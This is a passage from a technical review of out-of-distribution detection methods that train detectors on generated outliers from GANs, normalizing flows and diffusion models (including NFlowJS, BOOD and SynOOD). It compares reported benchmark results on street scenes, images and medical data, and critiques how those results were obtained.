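|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | VOS | 16 | 541 | 17 |
| RoadObstacle | Painted outliers | 474 | 83 | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | VOS | 291 | 440 | 2,359 |
| RoadAnomaly | Painted outliers | 419 | 312 | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | VOS | 334 | 1,594 | 921 |
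| LostAndFound | Painted outliers | 1,245 | 683 | 2,565 |

The gain is large, but between half and three-quarters of the new detector's alarms are still false, even though the test sets were chosen because they contain unusual objects. The share of false alarms would probably be higher on ordinary roads. Average precision on known objects fell by at most about 2 points.

Labelling errors mattered more than the number of outliers. A quarter of the painted images gave most of the benefit. But Stable Diffusion sometimes replaced a car with another car, and labelling the new car as unknown trained the detector to reject real cars. Correcting 1,307 such cases raised average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

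### Medical images and network traffic

Recent GAN studies in other safety-related fields mostly use the GAN differently. *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (Mu, Shi and Dogan, 2026) generates extra network traffic to train intrusion detectors. An autoencoder keeps the generated records close to real traffic, so they imitate known data and are not boundary samples. In tests that left one type of attack out of training, average AUROC on the unseen attacks rose by 3.9%, and the share detected at a 5% false-alarm rate rose by 4.8%. Adding realistic examples of known traffic can therefore also help detect unknown attacks.

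In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) train a GAN on frontal chest X-rays and use it as the detector. As in AnoGAN, the method searches for a noise input that makes the GAN reproduce the new image. Once the reproduction error falls below a set limit, a statistical test compares the generated image with the new one and flags the new one if they differ too much.

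The result depends heavily on that limit. Lowering it from 0.20 to 0.15 raised accuracy at detecting side views from 82.5% to 97.5%, though the number of search steps also changed slightly at the last setting. When side views were treated as normal instead, raising the limit from 0.20 to 0.40 improved accuracy from 78% to 92.5%. Karimi and colleagues identified the best limits from results that included the anomalies. A hospital with only normal images would not know whether to raise or lower the limit.

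## The same idea with normalizing flows and diffusion models

Several groups kept Lee and colleagues' approach of training a detector on generated boundary samples but replaced the GAN, which had covered only part of the boundary in tests. One replacement is a normalizing flow, the invertible kind of generator that BDSG uses to estimate density. Another is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and generates a new one by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often guided by a text description.

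### Why a flow should cover more

Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2020), in *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, trained a flow and a classifier together. The classifier keeps Lee's confidence loss. The flow, with density $q$, minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log q(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

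The second term comes from Lee's generator loss. The first term replaces the discriminator. It raises the density of the training images and heavily penalises a flow that assigns very low density to some of them. Suppose the data form two equally common clusters, and all but one in a million of a generator's samples fall in the first. For a flow, the first term is then 6.2 nats above its minimum. The loss of a GAN with an optimal discriminator is only 0.43 nats above its minimum, and can never be more than 1.39 nats above it.

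But this term rewards the flow for covering the data rather than the boundary around them. In the idealised case used earlier for Lee's loss, where the KL divergence is $\kappa$ on the data and 0 elsewhere, the best flow places a share $\min(1, 1/(\lambda\kappa))$ of its samples on normal data. With $\kappa = 1.85$ and $\lambda = 1$, that is 54%, compared with 19% for the GAN. A flow is therefore less likely to miss a cluster, but it also produces more "outliers" that are normal data.

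Grcić and colleagues repeated Lee's CIFAR-10 experiment with all three kinds of training:

| OOD test data | TNR, ordinary | TNR, GAN | TNR, flow | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, GAN | AUROC, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 14.0% | 12.7% | 14.8% | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.830 |
| LSUN | 14.0% | 26.8% | 46.5% | 0.408 | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| TinyImageNet | 14.0% | 28.1% | 33.7% | 0.398 | 0.662 | 0.797 |

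The flow does better in every row, and Grcić and colleagues did not tune $\lambda$ on the test anomalies. With such tuning, Lee's original GAN had caught more SVHN and TinyImageNet images than the flow does here. The classifier trained with the flow was also more accurate on its ordinary task (86.0% against 80.3%), so better general training may explain some of the gain.

### Unknown objects inside a street scene

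They focused mainly on segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel and one image can contain both known and unknown objects. During training, they paste a flow-generated patch at a random place in a street photograph. The network learns to label the ordinary pixels correctly and to give equal class probabilities inside the patch. The flow also trains on the part of the photograph that the patch covers. One flow can generate patches of many sizes, here 64 to 144 pixels wide, which is harder with a GAN.

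On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a set of street images with small objects on the road, average precision rose from 3.9% for the ordinary network to 6.8% with flow patches. Patches of plain noise raised it to 4.9%, about a third of that gain. Few of the GAN studies include this control.

Dividing the logits by 10 before applying softmax raised the flow's result further, to 16.5%. This helps because pixels on the border between two known objects often have low confidence. With 19 classes, a border pixel with two logits of 6 and the rest 0 has a highest probability of 0.49. A pixel on an unknown object, with one logit of 6 and the rest 3, has 0.53 and so looks more normal. Halving all the logits changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.20, which makes the unknown object look less normal than the border. The paper doesn't report rescaled results for the ordinary network or the noise patches, so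 the full rise to 16.5% can't be attributed to the flow.

### GAN, flow and real outliers compared

Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data*, improved the method and named it NFlowJS. They noticed that generated patches sometimes resemble real pieces of a scene, as expected from the calculation above. The KL penalty has no upper limit, so a few such patches can make the network less confident on normal pixels. They replaced it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69. With the same detection score, this raised average precision from 57.5% to 63.0% on AnomalyTrack, a set of road images with large unusual objects.

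They also swapped the generator, so this is the most direct test of a flow against a GAN. ObstacleTrack contains small obstacles on the road. FPR95 here is the share of normal pixels flagged when the detector finds 95% of anomalous pixels.

| Source of outliers | AnomalyTrack, average precision | AnomalyTrack, FPR95 | ObstacleTrack, average precision | ObstacleTrack, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
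| GAN images | 56.1% | 26.1% | 80.8% | 3.6% |
| Gaussian samples of features, as in VOS | 56.7% | 28.0% | 81.8% | 3.9% |
| Flow images | 61.4% | 21.7% | 94.9% | 0.1% |

The differences are much larger than the reported variation, which is at most 1.3 points. The flow's figures match those from a run without pre-training, so pre-training does not explain them. Grcić and colleagues attribute the differences to the flow's better coverage, and argue that the same should hold for any generator trained to maximise the density of its data. However, they measured detection, not coverage, and a flow also trains more stably than a GAN, which could explain the differences too.

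Whether flow patches can replace real outliers depends on the images. For aerial photographs with boats and harbours held out, flow patches gave an average precision of 44.1%, compared with 38.4% for objects pasted from everyday photographs. The pasted objects were photographed from the ground, which makes them poor substitutes for objects seen from above.

On street scenes the order can reverse, with real outliers working better than generated ones. In *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data*, Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2023) trained a small, fast network with a separate output for "outlier" and tested it on simulated streets. With its best score, the network reached an average precision of 24.6% after training on real objects and 12.1% after training on flow patches. With the outlier output alone, it reached 22.5% and 3.8%. That output works much like a reject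 class, and after training on the patches it seems to have learned to recognise little else. In *Hybrid Open-set Segmentation with Synthetic Negative Data*, Grcić and Šegvić (2023) allow a mixture of real and generated outliers.

The flow is needed only in training, which took about 38 hours on one graphics processor. In use, NFlowJS adds 7.8 milliseconds to the 46.5 milliseconds that segmenting a two-megapixel image takes. Its false alarms increase with distance, from 0.7% of normal pixels at 5–10 metres to 8.8% at 45–50 metres. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) ranked an early version first among camera-based methods of the time.

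### BOOD: pushing features across a class boundary

BOOD, the method of Liao and colleagues, uses Stable Diffusion, which learned from a huge collection of web images. It chooses where to place outliers in feature space and leaves the drawing to the diffusion model:

1. Train an image encoder so that the features of each image match the text embedding of its class name, which is the form of input that Stable Diffusion accepts.
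2. Move each training feature $z$ in small steps that make its correct label $y$ less likely, $z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z \ell(f(z), y))$, where $\ell$ is the loss of the classifier $f$ and $\alpha = 0.015$. Count the steps until the predicted class changes.
3. Keep the 5% of features that needed the fewest steps.
4. Push these across the class boundary, then two steps further.
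5. Put the result into the prompt in place of the class name, and generate 1,000 images per class.

A new classifier, a ResNet-34, then trains on the normal and generated images. Its loss combines cross-entropy with a term that separates the two sets by their energy, $E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{l_k}$. Energy keeps information that softmax discards. For example, the deer image's logits of 6, 3, 1 and 0 give "car" a probability of 94%, as do logits of −4, −7, −9 and −10, but the energy is −6.1 in the first case and +3.9 in the second.

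Liao and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 against digits, textures and three scene datasets, and 100 ImageNet classes against plants and animals, textures and two scene datasets. FPR95 is again the share of OOD images missed. DreamOOD, the method from *Dream the Impossible*, decodes low-density features with the same kind of diffusion model.

| Method | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, AUROC |
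|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 80.2% | 0.765 | 48.1% | 0.900 |
| Lee's GAN | 87.4% | 0.692 | 85.4% | 0.670 |
| VOS | 74.0% | 0.795 | 49.0% | 0.900 |
| DreamOOD | 40.3% | 0.902 | 38.8% | 0.920 |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 0.974 | 35.4% | 0.924 |

BOOD lowers FPR95 by about 30 points compared with DreamOOD on CIFAR-100, but by only 3 on ImageNet-100. It missed 52% of the textures in the ImageNet test, while a nearest-neighbour distance with no outlier training missed 13%.

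The CIFAR-100 ablation shows that placement matters. When Liao and colleagues decoded the selected features without pushing them across the boundary, AUROC fell to 0.078. The generated images were presumably still normal, so the detector learned to reject normal images. Pushing randomly chosen features across instead of the nearest 5% gave an AUROC of 0.898 and an FPR95 of 44.3%, slightly worse than DreamOOD. The method is therefore sensitive to its settings, which the researchers apparently compared on the same test sets they used for their reported results.

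The whole process took about 16.7 hours for BOOD and nearly the same for DreamOOD. Generating the images took 7.5 of those hours, and training the final classifier took 8.5. Moving the features took six minutes.

### SynOOD: removing the main object

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from NegLabel, a much stronger detector. NegLabel uses CLIP, a pre-trained model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. It compares each image with the known class names and with about 11,000 "negative labels", which are words for other things. It classifies an image as normal if the known names account for most of the total similarity.

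This fails for images that closely resemble a known class, so SynOOD makes such images for further training:

1. A language model that can read images lists everything in a training photograph except its main subject. For a panda, it might list bamboo, leaves and a railing.
2. Stable Diffusion partly covers the photograph with noise and redraws it from that list.
3. A ResNet-50 computes the energy of the new image. Its gradient adjusts the starting noise, and the image is redrawn, three times in all.

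The result should resemble the original image but no longer show a panda. In one published example, lipsticks became flowers in the same setting. To save computation, the method leaves the diffusion model's many denoising steps out of the gradient calculation. The loss as printed has the wrong sign, since lowering it would make the image look more like a known class. This is probably a misprint.

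CLIP then matches each generated image to a negative label. Li and colleagues use 50,000 generated images and 50,000 real ones to train a small layer on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder. They separately adjust about half of the negative labels' text features.

With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as normal data, they compared SynOOD with other detectors built on CLIP. The averages cover plants and animals, textures and two sets of scenes, SUN and Places:

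| Method | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | FPR95 on SUN | FPR95 on Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 0.942 | 25.4% | 20.5% | 35.6% |
| CSP | 0.958 | 17.5% | 13.7% | 29.3% |
| AdaNeg | 0.967 | 18.9% | 9.5% | 34.3% |
| SynOOD | 0.970 | 14.3% | 20.5% | 12.1% |

SynOOD cuts the misses on Places by two-thirds but leaves those on SUN unchanged, although both are similar sets of scene images, and the paper does not explain why. The headline gain of 11 points in FPR95 is over NegLabel, while the gain over CSP, the best of the other methods on that measure, is about 3 points.

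The most useful ablation keeps the detector and changes only the training images. Ordinary Stable Diffusion images of the negative labels gave an FPR95 of 21.9%, and the near-boundary images gave 14.3%. This control, which OMASGAN lacked, supports the claim that outliers close to the data are more useful for training. It does not separate the effect of the energy gradient from the effect of redrawing a training photograph.

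Near-OOD detection nevertheless stayed weak. On the ImageNet version of OpenOOD, SynOOD reduced the share of missed images from 25.7% to 17.1% for far-OOD, but only from 74.7% to 71.7% for near-OOD. Its near-OOD AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.822 for a conventional classifier that learned from far more normal images because it was trained on all of ImageNet. At inference, SynOOD adds less than 2 milliseconds per image to NegLabel's running time.

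### What pre-training contributes

Lee's GAN learned only from the detector's own training images. BOOD and SynOOD also draw on what Stable Diffusion and CLIP learned from the web, including many kinds of object and scene that appear in the tests. Part of their advantage may therefore come from outside images, as with Outlier Exposure, but supplied through a model instead of a dataset. Liao and colleagues expect BOOD to perform worse on data far from the diffusion model's training set, and medical scans are a plausible example. *GOOD* (2025), which uses a classifier to steer a diffusion model towards sparse regions, notes that the pre-trained model may also restrict the variety of outliers.

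In BOOD's tables, the comparison with Lee's GAN changes the loss, the score and the pre-training as well as the generator. RODEO's test is closer to a fair comparison because it used the same detector for GAN and diffusion outliers. It found a large advantage for diffusion under attack, although the diffusion model had text guidance that the GAN lacked.

### Which boundary, and how much of it?

Even with better images, a method still has to put the outliers in the right place. BOOD creates outliers by moving features across class boundaries, so they can land on normal data where classes overlap. Where classes are far apart, the outliers lie only in the gap between the classes, like the stray samples of an ordinary GAN, and leave the sides facing away from the gap uncovered. Liao and colleagues themselves warn that too many extra steps can carry a feature into another known class.

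Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, make this objection to crossing rules and a similar one to low-density rules, since a sparse region may correspond to no meaningful image at all. They score a feature $z$ by its distances $d$ to all $n$ training features $z_i$:

$$E(z) = -\varepsilon\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d(z, z_i)/\varepsilon}\Big)$$

The score rises as $z$ moves away from the data in any direction, so its contours surround the data as a support boundary should. Their method adds random noise to the highest-scoring training features and keeps candidates that pass a threshold but still resemble their original class. Requiring this resemblance keeps the images meaningful but excludes anomalies unlike every known class.

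Outlier generators rarely control density directly, according to *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (2026), which does so by adjusting a diffusion model's sampling without retraining the model. If used for detection, this approach could bring back BDSG's problem of misleading densities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also demonstrates that problem in a diffusion model.

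*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* creates outliers in feature space, without generating images. It finds the directions in which a class's features vary least, then moves from the class average along one of them until the Mahalanobis distance lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out normal data. This ties the boundary to a stated share of normal data, which neither BOOD nor SynOOD does. The paper reports better near-OOD detection than earlier methods and argues that the usual far-OOD tests obscure this harder case. But its samples leave the data only along low-variance directions, so an anomaly that differs along a high-variance direction may still lie outside the range covered in training.
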